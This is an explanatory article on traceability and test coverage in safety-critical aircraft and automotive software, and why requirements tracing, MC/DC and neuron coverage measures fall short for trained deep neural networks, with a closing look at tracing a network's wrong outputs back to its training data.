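# Traceability and quality measurement of deep neural networks in safety-critical systems

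## How is conventional software shown to be safe?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or severely damage property or the environment. Examples include the flight controls of an airliner, the brakes of a car and the emergency shutdown system of a chemical plant, all of which use software. Regulators accept this software largely because its developers can show which requirement justifies each piece of code and which tests check each requirement. Engineers call these recorded links traceability.

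A deep neural network is a program that learns its function from example data, and its developers cannot trace its parts to requirements as they can with conventional software. Yet networks outperform hand-written software in some tasks, such as recognising pedestrians in camera images. Whether a network can perform a safety-critical function depends on what could replace the missing traceability evidence, which in turn depends on what that evidence achieves for conventional software. Aviation probably has the strictest tradition of requiring such evidence.

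### Faults, errors and failures

Safety engineers give different meanings to "fault", "error" and "failure", which people use interchangeably in everyday speech. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie et al., 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system departs from correct service, an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the cause of the error. Suppose a programmer working on a car's braking software types "greater than" instead of "less than". The mistyped sign is the fault, and it may lie dormant for years until an input reaches that line and the program computes a wrong value, which is the error. Many errors never cause a failure, but if this one reaches the brakes and the car does not stop, the system has failed.

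Aviation documents use the word "error" differently. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on the safety of aircraft systems, defines an error as a mistake that a person makes, for instance in a requirement, a design or a repair.

Faults are also either random or systematic. Random faults arise by chance in hardware, such as when a solder joint cracks or radiation flips a bit in memory. Systematic faults are in the design and recur whenever the same conditions do. A program does not wear out, so all its faults are systematic and every copy has them. A second, identical computer running the same program therefore helps against a burnt-out chip but not against a bug.

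Reliability and robustness are also separate measures of quality. Reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time or number of demands, under a stated operational profile, which gives the probability of each kind of input in real use. Robustness is the degree to which an output stays correct under a specified disturbance to the input. A system can score well on one and badly on the other. For example, a system that always fails under a particular disturbance is not robust to it, but can still be reliable if that disturbance almost never occurs in service.

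### Targets for the worst failures

Aircraft safety work starts with engineers listing the ways each function could fail and grading each failure by its effects. Failures include malfunction and unintended function, which according to *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* are often more serious than loss of function. Ground spoilers, for example, are panels on top of the wing that rise after touchdown and destroy lift, so that the aircraft's weight settles on the wheels and the brakes can grip. If they stay down after landing, the aircraft needs more runway, but if they rise in flight, it may crash.

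The FAA sorts failure conditions into five classes by severity and sets an allowable average probability for each. Each class also corresponds to an integrity level, which is the degree of rigour required. For aircraft software, these levels are called design assurance levels and run from DAL A to DAL E.

| Failure condition | Typical effects | Allowable probability per flight hour | Software level |
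|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries; much smaller safety margins | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor | Some discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | On the order of 10⁻³ or less (no calculation needed) | D |
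| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E |

The figure of 10⁻⁹, one occurrence in a billion flight hours, has a rough origin. In the 1960s the British authority that was certifying Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours, and estimated that the aircraft's own systems caused a tenth of them. It later assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

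10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The FAA has kept the value because aircraft have remained acceptably safe in service under this scheme. It does not accept the calculation alone as proof, and its rules also forbid any design in which a single failure, however improbable, leads to catastrophe.

Other industries have their own scales. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, grades safety goals by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from ASIL A to ASIL D. The target for random hardware failures that violate a safety goal is below 10⁻⁸ per hour at ASIL D and below 10⁻⁷ per hour at ASIL B and C. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, has safety integrity levels from SIL 1 to SIL 4. For a function that operates continuously, SIL 4 corresponds to between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. For a function that acts only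 on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, SIL 4 corresponds to a failure probability between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ per demand. These targets are not directly comparable because the aviation target covers one failure condition, the ISO target one safety goal and the IEC target one safety function.

### Why software gets a process and no failure rate

For hardware, engineers can check such targets by calculation. They run many copies of a valve or relay, count how many break, and combine the resulting rates into a failure probability for the whole system. But the industry has no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors, according to *Introduction to DO-178C*, a guide from Rapita Systems, which makes software verification tools.

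It is hard to give a program a meaningful failure rate. A program with a systematic fault fails whenever a triggering input arrives and works the rest of the time. Its failure rate is therefore the rate at which triggering inputs arrive, but nobody knows which inputs trigger a fault that hasn't been found. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, a NASA publication with co-authors from Boeing, Rockwell Collins and the FAA, conclude that statistical methods that work well for physical devices do not work for software. Testing every possible input would remove this uncertainty, but the FAA considers exhaustive testing of complex systems either impossible, because nobody can determine all the system's states, or impractical, because it would require too many tests.

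So the regulator accepts a different kind of evidence, which it calls development assurance. This is planned and systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that the developers have found and corrected the mistakes in requirements, design and implementation. The work must be more rigorous when the possible failure is worse. Guides often print 10⁻⁹ next to level A, but that number applies to the failure condition of the aircraft, and nobody has derived a failure rate for software from its development to level A. The process is a compromise, supported by engineering judgement and the record of the aircraft that went through it.

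### One requirement, from the aircraft to the test

The process for aircraft software comes from DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011 to replace DO-178B from 1992. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) says that level A requires tracing in both directions through system requirements, high-level software requirements, low-level software requirements and source code. Tests are linked to the requirements. An invented requirement for the ground spoilers illustrates this chain.

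| Level | Identifier | Content | Traces up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| System requirement | SYS_4 | The ground spoilers shall not extend in flight. | Aircraft safety assessment |
| High-level requirement | HLR_12 | The software shall permit extension only when the landing gear indicates that the aircraft is on the ground. | SYS_4 |
| Low-level requirement | LLR_31 | The function `spoilers_allowed` shall return true if there is weight on the wheels or the wheel speed exceeds 70 knots, and false otherwise. | HLR_12 |
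| Source code | `spoilers_allowed` | The function below | LLR_31 |
| Test | TEST_31 | Call the function with chosen inputs and compare each result with LLR_31. | LLR_31 |

The low-level requirement is the hinge. Under DO-178C it has to be precise enough for a programmer to write the code from it with no further information, and here the step is short:

```c
/* [LLR_31] */
bool spoilers_allowed(bool weight_on_wheels, int wheel_speed_kt)
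{
    return weight_on_wheels || wheel_speed_kt > 70;
}
```

The two vertical bars mean "or". The comment in the first line is the trace. According to *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018), an engineer typically looks up the code and the requirement and types such a comment by hand. A reader can then follow the traces down from SYS_4 to the line of code that keeps the spoilers down in flight and the test that checked it, or up from that line to learn why it exists.

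The figure of 70 knots does not appear in any higher requirement, because a designer chose it. DO-178 calls this a derived requirement, and developers must document and test it like any other. Hayhurst and colleagues warn that if it is left undocumented, there will probably be no test for it, and the list of requirements will not show that anything is missing.

Tracing exposes two kinds of mistake. The first is code that no requirement calls for. Suppose a programmer wants mechanics to be able to test the spoilers while the aircraft is on jacks, with no weight on its wheels, and adds the line `if (maintenance_mode) return true;` at the top of the function. The line works as intended, but it traces to no requirement, and if maintenance mode ever came on in flight, it would permit what SYS_4 forbids. Zietsman notes that in certification, such extraneous code is a finding against the applicant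 even if it works correctly.

The opposite mistake is a requirement that no code implements. Suppose another requirement, LLR_32, is that the function must ignore the wheel speed when the speed sensor reports a defect. A search for the tag [LLR_32] finds nothing in the source, and nothing in the function handles a defective sensor, because somebody forgot to implement the requirement. Someone reading only the code would be unlikely to notice, since the function looks complete.

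A trace on its own is weak evidence, because anyone can type a tag above the wrong function. Aravantinos and Diehl treat traces as a pragmatic substitute for a proper argument that the code is justified, since tracing at least forces engineers to think of a justification and gives an assessor a place to start asking questions. A team may write the code and the requirements in either order, as long as the finished set is coherent.

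### Structural coverage

Testers derive their tests from the requirements, not from the code, because a tester who reads the expected result off the code will tend to confirm whatever the code does. After the tests have run, a second check, called structural coverage, measures how much of the code they exercised. The check is needed because requirements are rarely detailed enough to determine every branch of a program, so a test suite can satisfy all of them while some branch never runs. It would expose the spoiler function's maintenance line a second time, because no requirement mentions maintenance mode, so no test switches it on and the line never runs. The engineers then have to find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the line should be removed.

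The required test coverage depends on the software level. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, every decision must also come out both true and false. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Hayhurst and colleagues explain the differences using the decision "A or B". The spoiler function has the same form, with A for weight on the wheels and B for a wheel speed above 70 knots. The table gives the results of the correct code and of four faulty versions, with the wrong results in bold.

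| What the programmer wrote | A true, B false | A false, B true | Both false | Both true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B (correct) | true | true | false | true |
| A alone | true | **false** | false | true |
| B alone | **false** | true | false | true |
| A and B | **false** | **false** | false | true |
| A or B, but not both | true | true | false | **false** |

Any test executes the function's only statement, so one test is enough for statement coverage. For decision coverage, "A true, B false" and "both false" are enough, since the outcome is true once and false once. Code that omits the wheel speed would pass both tests. If each condition, as well as the decision, must take both values, then "both true" and "both false" are enough, and three of the four faulty versions pass both tests.

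MC/DC requires three tests: "A true, B false", "A false, B true" and "both false". Only A changes between the first and the last, and only B changes between the second and the last. The outcome changes in both cases. These tests reveal a missing condition or a mistaken "and", but not the error in the bottom row, which would keep the spoilers down in an ordinary landing with weight on the wheels and the wheels spinning fast. Only the fourth combination, "both true", reveals that error. A tester who works from LLR_31 has good reason to include this combination even though MC/DC does not require it.

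With two conditions, trying all four combinations takes one more test than MC/DC. The difference grows quickly, because *n* conditions have 2ⁿ combinations, while MC/DC needs about *n* + 1 tests. Among some 20,000 logical expressions in the software of five avionics units from 1995, two had 36 or more conditions. For 36 independent conditions, MC/DC needs 37 tests, while trying every combination needs almost 69 billion, which would take nearly 22 years at a hundred tests per second.

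Coverage also misses some faults. If LLR_32 is forgotten, there is no code to cover, so the omission has to be found through the trace. If 70 knots is the wrong threshold, the trace will be complete, the tests will pass and coverage will reach 100%, but the spoilers will still behave incorrectly. Avižienis and colleagues count this as a failure, because their definition includes cases where the specification did not adequately describe the system's intended function. People have to find such faults by reviewing the requirements, which they can do because the requirements are written in a form that people can read.

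### What a deep neural network is

A deep neural network also turns an input into an output, for instance a camera image into boxes around the pedestrians in it. It does this in a sequence of layers, each of which multiplies the numbers from the layer before by numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple fixed function. Engineers choose the number and kind of layers, but a training program sets the weights, of which a network may have millions or more. The engineers collect training data, here images in which people have marked the pedestrians, and define a loss, a formula whose value grows as the network's output gets further from the marked answer. The training program then adjusts the weights in many small steps to reduce the loss over the training data. The engineers check the result on images that they kept out of training, and if it is not good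 enough, they change the layers or the settings and train again. Once they are satisfied, they normally freeze the weights and install the network, which then computes a fixed function and no longer learns.

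## Why can requirements not be traced into a trained network?

A car that has to brake for people in the road could have this high-level software requirement: "The software shall detect every pedestrian within 50 metres in the camera image." Engineers can trace this requirement up to the car's safety assessment, as they can with the ground spoilers. Below it they need a low-level requirement from which a programmer could write the code. For the spoilers, one sentence with a threshold of 70 knots was enough. For the car, the low-level requirement would have to define a pedestrian in terms of pixel values, including a child in a raincoat, a man bending over a pram and a woman half hidden by a parked van. Nobody has written such a definition, so the chain stops at the high-level requirement, and engineers have no requirement from which to work out that a particular weight should be 0.37 and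 not 0.12.

Aravantinos and Diehl argue that requirements normally cannot be traced into a network. If engineers could refine the high-level requirement into an architecture and low-level requirements, they could program the parts by hand and would have little reason to train a network. They use networks where such attempts have failed. In computer vision, networks outperformed decades of human engineering by learning better ways to divide up the problem. The trace therefore breaks mainly because of the kind of function people give to networks, and only partly because of how networks are built.

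### What takes the place of requirements and code

Low-level requirements have to be sufficient for writing the code, so Aravantinos and Diehl looked for what is sufficient for producing a network. A training program produces the weights from the training data, the network architecture and what they call the learning configuration, which includes everything else that influences training, such as the loss, the step size, the random seed and the software and hardware versions. These three inputs together determine the weights, so Aravantinos and Diehl replace the low-level requirements with them.

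| Conventional software | Trained network | Example for the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| High-level requirement | The same | Detect every pedestrian within 50 metres |
| Low-level requirements and software architecture | Training data, network architecture and learning configuration | Images with marked pedestrians; number and kind of layers; loss and random seed |
| Source code | Inference architecture and weight values | The hand-written code for the layers, as installed in the car, and the numbers from training |
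| High-level tests | Validation and test data | Marked images that the engineers kept out of training |
| Low-level tests | None | None |

This replacement is sufficient, but people cannot review it in the same way. An engineer can compare LLR_31 with the spoiler function and see that they agree, but nobody can check 100,000 images against a list of weights like this. Aravantinos and Diehl compare the training program to a code generator, whose output also needs a separate justification before anyone trusts it, although an engineer can read generated code. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, 2017) calls the training data an implicit specification. The data specify what the output should be for certain inputs, but the knowledge in them is not written down as it is in a traffic rule.

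The tests change too. When the spoiler function fails a test, engineers can find the fault and correct it. Aravantinos and Diehl do not expect a network to pass every test, because people use networks for functions that networks perform imperfectly. Missing a pedestrian in a test image lowers the network's score, and engineers have to decide what score is good enough. There are no low-level tests, because there are no low-level requirements to derive them from.

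Aravantinos and Diehl reject the idea of tracing each weight to the training images that influenced it most, because nobody can say what an individual neuron (the unit that computes one of the sums in a layer) is for. A program could create these links in principle, but a reviewer who followed one to the images might still not know whether the weight was justified. Aravantinos and Diehl propose tracing the data and the engineers' decisions separately instead.

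### Tracing the data

Aravantinos and Diehl use the requirement "The function shall recognize obstacles in urban context" as their example. All the training images come from cities, so an engineer could trace each one to this requirement. The trace would be correct but useless, because it would not explain why any particular image is in the dataset or show that an image is missing.

They therefore put a document called a domain coverage model between the requirement and the data. It divides the domain into parts, such as one-way streets and roundabouts. Each image traces to a part, and each part traces to the requirement. This restores some of the checks that traces allow in conventional software. A part with no images is like the forgotten requirement LLR_32, and an image that fits no part is like the maintenance line. The labels may also need a model, for instance to check that the marked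 pedestrians appear in all areas of the image. Writing the model can also expose ambiguities in the requirement, such as whether a stretch of motorway inside the city limits is urban.

Deciding how finely to divide the domain is hard. Suppose the engineers distinguish five types of road, four kinds of weather, three levels of light and four levels of pedestrian occlusion. That makes 240 combinations, so a dataset of 120,000 images averages 500 images per combination. If they add six more factors with three values each, there are 174,960 combinations, more than the number of images. Aravantinos and Diehl say that a part is too coarse if too many images trace to it and too fine if too few do, but they do not define "too many" or "too few". They expect engineers to settle the level of detail after seeing at least some of the data, which is unusual for a requirement but compatible with DO-178C.

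The domain coverage model is closely related to the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which a system is meant to work. According to Zietsman, ED-324, an AI standard that the European aviation body EUROCAE is developing, shifts the emphasis from complete requirements to a complete ODD, and from tracing code to tracing the lineage of data and models. Lineage is a record of where the data came from, how people changed them and which version produced which network. Zietsman's account is second-hand and comes from a preprint that promotes his own framework for AI governance documents.

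Lineage has practical uses. Aravantinos and Diehl note that teams easily lose track of which version of a dataset they used to train a network, and they consider it essential to trace the data back to their sources, including the calibration of the sensors. If a team discovers that a camera was out of alignment for a week, it can use a good record to find the affected images and the networks trained on them. If it also has the learning configuration, it should be able to repeat the training. But a team can't correct a network as precisely as conventional software, where it can trace a changed requirement to the few lines that need revising. When the images change, the team has to train the network again, which can alter any of its weights, so the old test results no longer apply.

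Lineage is weakest for pretrained networks. Teams often take a network that somebody else trained for another task, remove its last layers and train the rest on their own images. Aravantinos and Diehl list this as an open problem because their traces do not extend to the earlier training, which has no connection to the final task. If the supplier does not disclose the original training data, a domain coverage model will describe only the images that the team added, which may be a small fraction of those that shaped the weights. The team also cannot remove bad data from the original training set or repeat that training. Nor can they rule out that the set included some of their test images, in which case the test score may be too high.

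### Tracing the engineers' decisions

Engineers develop a network by trial and error, keeping a change to the layers or settings if it improves the result. The history of such changes does not matter in conventional software, but Aravantinos and Diehl think it is often the only way to understand why a network has its final form, so they include it in the trace.

The method requires a metric, a formula that grades the network's output. The metric should reflect the function. For instance, it could tolerate mistaking a car for a pedestrian but not a pedestrian for a car. The engineers link each version of the network to the previous version and to that previous version's metric value. A reviewer can then check that each change was an improvement. Suppose version 14 misses 3.1% of the pedestrians in the validation images and version 15, which has one more layer, misses 2.8%. In the trace, this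 difference justifies the extra layer. If the engineers later change the metric, they have to recheck the whole sequence.

Aravantinos and Diehl admit that developers could cheat by delivering only the last version and claiming that it was their first attempt. The rules could require everyone to start from a catalogue of simple networks, but a developer could still hide the versions in between. The rules could then limit the size of each change, say to one additional layer. But some networks improve only after several layers have been added, so this limit might exclude good designs. Suppliers may also refuse to hand over the sequence of versions because it reveals how they work. The scheme also assumes that the dataset stays fixed, while many developers of automated vehicles collect data continuously.

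Even an accurate record of successive versions shows only that each scored better than the last, not why a change such as an added layer helped. Repeatedly choosing versions by their scores on the same validation images also favours those that happen to suit those images. Engineers therefore keep a separate test dataset and use it once, after the last change.

### Whether the traces justify confidence

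The safety conference SAFECOMP rejected Aravantinos and Diehl's paper in 2019, and they printed the anonymous reviews in an appendix. One reviewer objected that the domain coverage model gives no confidence that the trained network will fulfil its high-level requirement, but praised the traces to metric values as an excellent combination of design and testing traceability. Another found both ideas too rough and wanted a concrete metric.

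An earlier experiment supports the objection to the domain coverage model. Cheng and colleagues studied a network that suggests how a car on a motorway should move, based on 84 inputs describing the car's speed, the nearest vehicles and the road. One safety requirement was that the network must never suggest a high speed to the left when there is a vehicle on the left. After checking that the training data contained no examples of this behaviour, they trained networks of several sizes on it and calculated the highest leftward speed that each could suggest with a vehicle on the left. For the five networks where the calculation succeeded, this speed ranged from 0.47 to 2.11 metres per second. To their surprise, not all the networks could guarantee the safety property. All five had the same trace from data to requirement, so nobody could have used the trace to identify which were safe.

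In a conventional trace, a reviewer can follow the link between LLR_31 and the spoiler function and check whether the code does what the requirement demands. The main difference with a neural network is that the link leads to a set of images, and the network may or may not have learned what they show. The traces can show that the engineers thought about rain and roundabouts, but the engineers have to examine the network itself to find out whether it handles them.

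### Determinism is not the problem

Non-determinism, another common explanation for why networks cannot be certified like other software, applies only to some networks. Zietsman gives this reason, among others. A non-deterministic network can produce different outputs from the same input. Many language models do this because the program that runs them picks each word partly at random. A pedestrian detector with fixed weights normally contains no random step, so it draws the same boxes each time it receives the same image.

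However, computers round numbers, so the last digits of a sum can depend on the order of addition, which may differ between chips or software libraries. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which the order makes no difference in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The guarantee fails in some faster modes, such as 16-bit arithmetic. Ordinary trained networks usually do not meet these conditions, but developers can make them as repeatable as the spoiler function by keeping the hardware, software and order of operations the same.

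The main difficulty, which Zietsman also mentions, is that the network's behaviour does not follow from its requirements. An engineer can tell from LLR_31, without running anything, that the function returns true at 71 knots. Nobody can work out from "detect every pedestrian" what a particular network will do with the next image. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from DAVE-2, an Nvidia network that steers a car. For one image of a road, the network's output was a left turn, which was correct. For a slightly darker version of the same image, its output was a right turn, into the guardrail. A pass on one image is therefore weak evidence about a similar one. Repeating a passed test on the same image provides no new information either, because a deterministic network will produce the same output every time.

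### Why code coverage says little

In conventional software, structural coverage reveals code that the tests never ran. This check is almost useless for a neural network, because the program that runs the network multiplies, adds and applies a fixed function in each layer, whatever the input. Pei and colleagues ran ten randomly chosen inputs through each of 15 networks, including image classifiers, steering networks and malware detectors. The ten inputs executed every line of code in all 15 networks, and a single input was enough for most of them.

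MC/DC does not help either, according to Cheng and colleagues, for reasons that depend on the fixed function in each neuron. If the function is a smooth curve, such as the arctangent, there are no branches and one test satisfies MC/DC. But many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so each neuron contains an "if". Cheng and colleagues call MC/DC intractable for these networks because the number of possible branch combinations grows exponentially with the number of neurons. With only 100 neurons, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. However, this argument applies to testing every combination, whereas MC/DC requires only that tests produce both outcomes of each "if".

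Even full modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) would achieve less in a neural network than in conventional software. Engineers can judge an untested line of code by looking for its requirement. When no test activates a neuron, they have no requirement to look for, so they do not know whether the neuron recognises something rare and important or nothing at all.

### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues proposed a measure designed for networks, called neuron coverage. It is the proportion of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold *t* for at least one test input:

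neuron coverage = neurons with an output above *t* for at least one test ÷ all neurons.

Neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold, depends strongly on the threshold chosen. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, give an example with six neurons, four with outputs above 0 and one with an output above 0.75. The same test therefore achieves 67% coverage with a threshold of 0 and 17% with a threshold of 0.75.

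At a threshold of 0.75, the ten random inputs that executed all the code covered between 0.3% and 33.1% of the neurons. So neuron coverage can at least distinguish small sets of tests from large ones, which code coverage cannot. But a tester also wants to know whether tests with higher coverage find more faults.

To find faults, a tester also needs to know the correct output. LLR_31 provides it for the spoilers, but a new camera image may have no label. The method in *DeepXplore* compares several networks trained for the same task. It changes an ordinary image step by step so that one network disagrees with the others and inactive neurons become active. If the networks disagree, at least one of them is wrong. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes another approach, in which the tester makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as adding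 fog to a picture of a road, and checks that the steering angle stays about the same.

For each of three steering networks, DeepXplore started from 2,000 images and produced between 1,720 and 1,930 on which the networks disagreed. These numbers do not show that neuron coverage was responsible. In a separate experiment with handwritten digits, Pei and colleagues ran the search three times with coverage as one of its goals and three times without. Including coverage reduced the number of disagreements each time, for example from 871 to 776, and increased coverage by only one or two percentage points. Pei and colleagues still considered including it beneficial, because the altered images were more varied and so less likely to repeat the same mistake.

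*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers a simpler explanation for such successes. Adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a network fail, exist almost everywhere, so a search for them will find them whether or not it increases coverage.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested more directly whether higher neuron coverage exposes more errors. They modified two standard methods for creating adversarial examples to also activate more neurons, then generated 2,095 sets of tests, with more than 200,000 images in total, for eight networks. Coverage and errors had a strong positive correlation in only 2 of 64 comparisons and a negative correlation in 33. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural, with a negative correlation in 44 of the 64 comparisons. The study counted only successful adversarial attacks as defects, so it does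 not show how well coverage predicts errors on ordinary images, such as a missed pedestrian at dusk. The researchers warn against making neuron coverage the goal when generating tests, but they do not call it useless.

Neural Coverage (NLC), a more elaborate measure proposed in 2023, has no threshold and measures how much the outputs of neurons vary, individually and together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, found that adding tests can reduce NLC, which should never happen with a coverage measure. Suppose two tests produce the outputs +10 and −10 in a neuron, giving a variance of 100. Adding two tests with the outputs +5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5, although the larger set still includes both original tests.

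NLC's designers had proposed ignoring any test that does not increase the value, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. If +5 and −5 come first, all four tests count and the final value is 62.5, while in the opposite order it is 100. Kim and colleagues shuffled the same set of real photographs 20 times and found differences of up to 10.42% between the highest and lowest values. A developer could therefore reach a required level of coverage by reordering the tests.

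Kim and colleagues also questioned whether coverage should be expected to reflect a test set's ability to find faults. They introduced faults into a network to create 101 faulty versions. An ordinary set of test images exposed 44 of them, while a set of slightly altered images, which the designers of NLC had assumed to be weaker, exposed 46. The difference is small, but it contradicts the assumed ranking. Researchers still have no comprehensive collection of real faults in networks on which to compare such measures.

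The results for language models are similar. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested several coverage measures on transformers, the networks behind current language models. Inputs that caused errors increased coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with random noise, which suggests that the measures respond to new inputs but hardly at all to errors. They were better at measuring variety, and correctly reflected how diverse the inputs were in 26 of 33 configurations. So neuron coverage may help a tester notice that a thousand test images are much alike, but a high value is poor evidence that the tests would have found the network's faults.

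### Networks written from a specification

If the missing low-level requirement causes the problem, the problem should disappear for functions that people can specify exactly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues provide a test of this. They gave a language model plain-language specifications, such as the rule for the check digit in a card number, and the model wrote a short program that set every weight of a small network. The process used no training and no example data.

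The researchers proved that 12 of 15 such networks compute the correct result for every input in a stated domain. For a calculator of 8-bit numbers, they tried all 327,680 inputs. The card-number rule has 10¹⁶ possible inputs, too many to try, but the network can reach only 145 distinct internal states while reading them, so checking those states was enough. The proofs also establish where a network stops working. One network calculates the shortest path through a map and is exact up to a distance of 4,096. As the researchers predicted, it first failed at step 4,097 on a path with steps of length 1.

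Engineers can locate mistakes in these networks. The network that calculates the day of the week was initially off by one day for every date because the language model had written one constant as 4 instead of 5. After the researchers corrected the constant, the network passed for all dates from 1600 to 2399. They could fix it the way engineers fix conventional software because each weight had a known purpose.

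Training networks of the same design on examples gave very different results for some tasks. Networks trained on more than 10 million card numbers did no better than guessing at distinguishing valid numbers from invalid ones. Networks trained on dates between 1900 and 2099 gave the correct weekday for at most 15.4% of dates in other centuries, compared with 14.3% for guessing. The specification covered those centuries, but the examples did not contain enough information about them. For other tasks, such as checking completed Sudoku grids, the trained networks made no errors in the researchers' tests.

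The researchers also measured how well testing can replace a proof. They changed single weights in their networks and collected 567 changes that made a network incorrect for at least one input. The proofs identified all 567, while random testing with 20,000 inputs missed 42 of them, or 7.4%.

This approach does not extend to the pedestrian detector. Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified no transformers and no networks for tasks without an exact specification, and the networks they did certify are tiny by current standards. They also note that for a rule on its own, an ordinary program is simpler than a network. Aravantinos and Diehl similarly expect engineers to program a function by hand when they can specify it. A proof also shows only that a network matches its specification, so if the specification contained an outdated tax table, a network that implemented it would pass.

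## Can a wrong output be traced to its cause?

When conventional software fails, engineers reproduce the failure, trace the computation to the first wrong value, correct the line that produced it and rerun the tests. Suppose a programmer typed `wheel_speed_kt < 70` in the spoiler function instead of `> 70`. The wheels don't turn in flight, so the function permits the spoilers to extend. An engineer who steps through the call sees "true" where LLR_31 requires "false", and changes one character. She can also work out that the fault affects every input without weight on the wheels, except a speed of exactly 70 knots.

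Suppose the pedestrian detector misses a man bending over a pram. Engineers can repeat the failure, because the same image gives the same output, and they can print every number the network computed. Unless a hardware fault has changed a weight, each multiplication is correct and the code does what its programmers intended. But no requirement gives the correct value for any of these numbers, so engineers can't point to a step where the computation first goes wrong.

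### Candidate causes

They can still list possible causes and test them.

| Possible cause | How it could lead to the missed man | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | Hardly any training images show people bending over | Add such images and train again |
| Wrong labels | The people who marked the images overlooked bent figures | Correct the labels and train again |
| Spurious feature | Most pedestrians in the training images stood on pavements, so the network relies on the pavement | Edit a pavement into the image and see whether the output changes |
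| Architecture | The layers shrink the image so much that a distant figure almost vanishes | Train a network with finer resolution on the same images |
| Shift in operating conditions | The car has a new camera with different colours | Photograph the same scene with the old camera |

In the survey *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021), many of them from the German car industry, consider it unrealistic to expect training data to cover every situation. They mention changes in weather and camera set-up, and events such as a carnival or a cycling race, as sources of mismatch with the training data.

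Several causes can be present at once. A single success after retraining is also weak evidence for the suspected cause, because the new network may detect the man for a reason unrelated to the added images.

### From the output back to the training images

A more systematic approach is to ask how the output would have changed if a particular image had been left out of training. Testing this by experiment takes one training run per image. Images also act in combination, so dividing responsibility among them exactly would require a run for every possible subset. *Bergson* (2026), which describes a software library for this kind of analysis, gives the number as 2ⁿ runs for *n* examples, which is more than a million for only 20 images.

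Influence functions estimate the answer without retraining. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) gives the formula for the influence of a training example zᵢ on a test example z:

I(zᵢ, z) = −∇L(z, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ, θ̂)

Here θ̂ is the trained weights and L is the loss. The last term, ∇L(zᵢ, θ̂), is the gradient of the loss on the training example, which gives how fast that loss would rise as each weight increased. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the trained weights. Multiplying the last term by −H⁻¹ converts it into a shift of the weights, which is larger in directions where the average training loss curves gently and smaller where it curves sharply. The first gradient converts this shift into a change in the loss on the test example.

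The result, *I*, is the rate at which the test loss changes when the training example zᵢ is given slightly more weight. Each of the *n* examples has weight 1/*n*, so removing zᵢ changes the test loss by about −*I*/*n*. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) applies this formula to robots that learned their behaviour from data.

The calculation is easy to follow for a model with a single weight, θ, which is its estimate for every input. Its loss on a value y is ½(y − θ)². Training on 100 values with an average of 5 sets θ to 5. One of the values, 15, is a typing error. For a test value of 4, the loss is 0.5. The gradients are 5 − 15 = −10 for the typing error and 5 − 4 = 1 for the test value, and H is 1, so the influence is 10. Removing the error should therefore lower the test loss by 10/100, to 0.4. Retraining without it gives θ = 4.899 and a loss of 0.404.

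The formula fits deep networks less well because its derivation assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped and that training ended at the bottom. The loss of a deep network has many valleys and flat stretches, and engineers often stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. The Hessian of a network with a million weights also has 10¹² entries, so programs have to approximate its inverse.

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) compares such estimates across networks of different sizes. They were fairly accurate in small networks, often wrong in ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, and highly imprecise on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. Accuracy also depended on the test image, and an investigator cannot choose which image the network got wrong. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023)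 re-examines these experiments and concludes that the validation procedures may be responsible for some of the fragility. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* reports that a small change to the test image can also change which training images appear influential, and that in a simple network this became worse as the number of inputs grew.

### How accurate the newer methods are

Researchers now commonly check attribution with a retraining test called the linear datamodeling score. They train networks on many random subsets of the training data, each containing, say, half the examples. For each subset, they add up the attribution scores of its examples to predict the output. They then rank the subsets by predicted and by actual output and calculate the correlation between the two rankings. A score of 1 means the predicted order is correct, though the predicted sizes of the effects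 may still be wrong.

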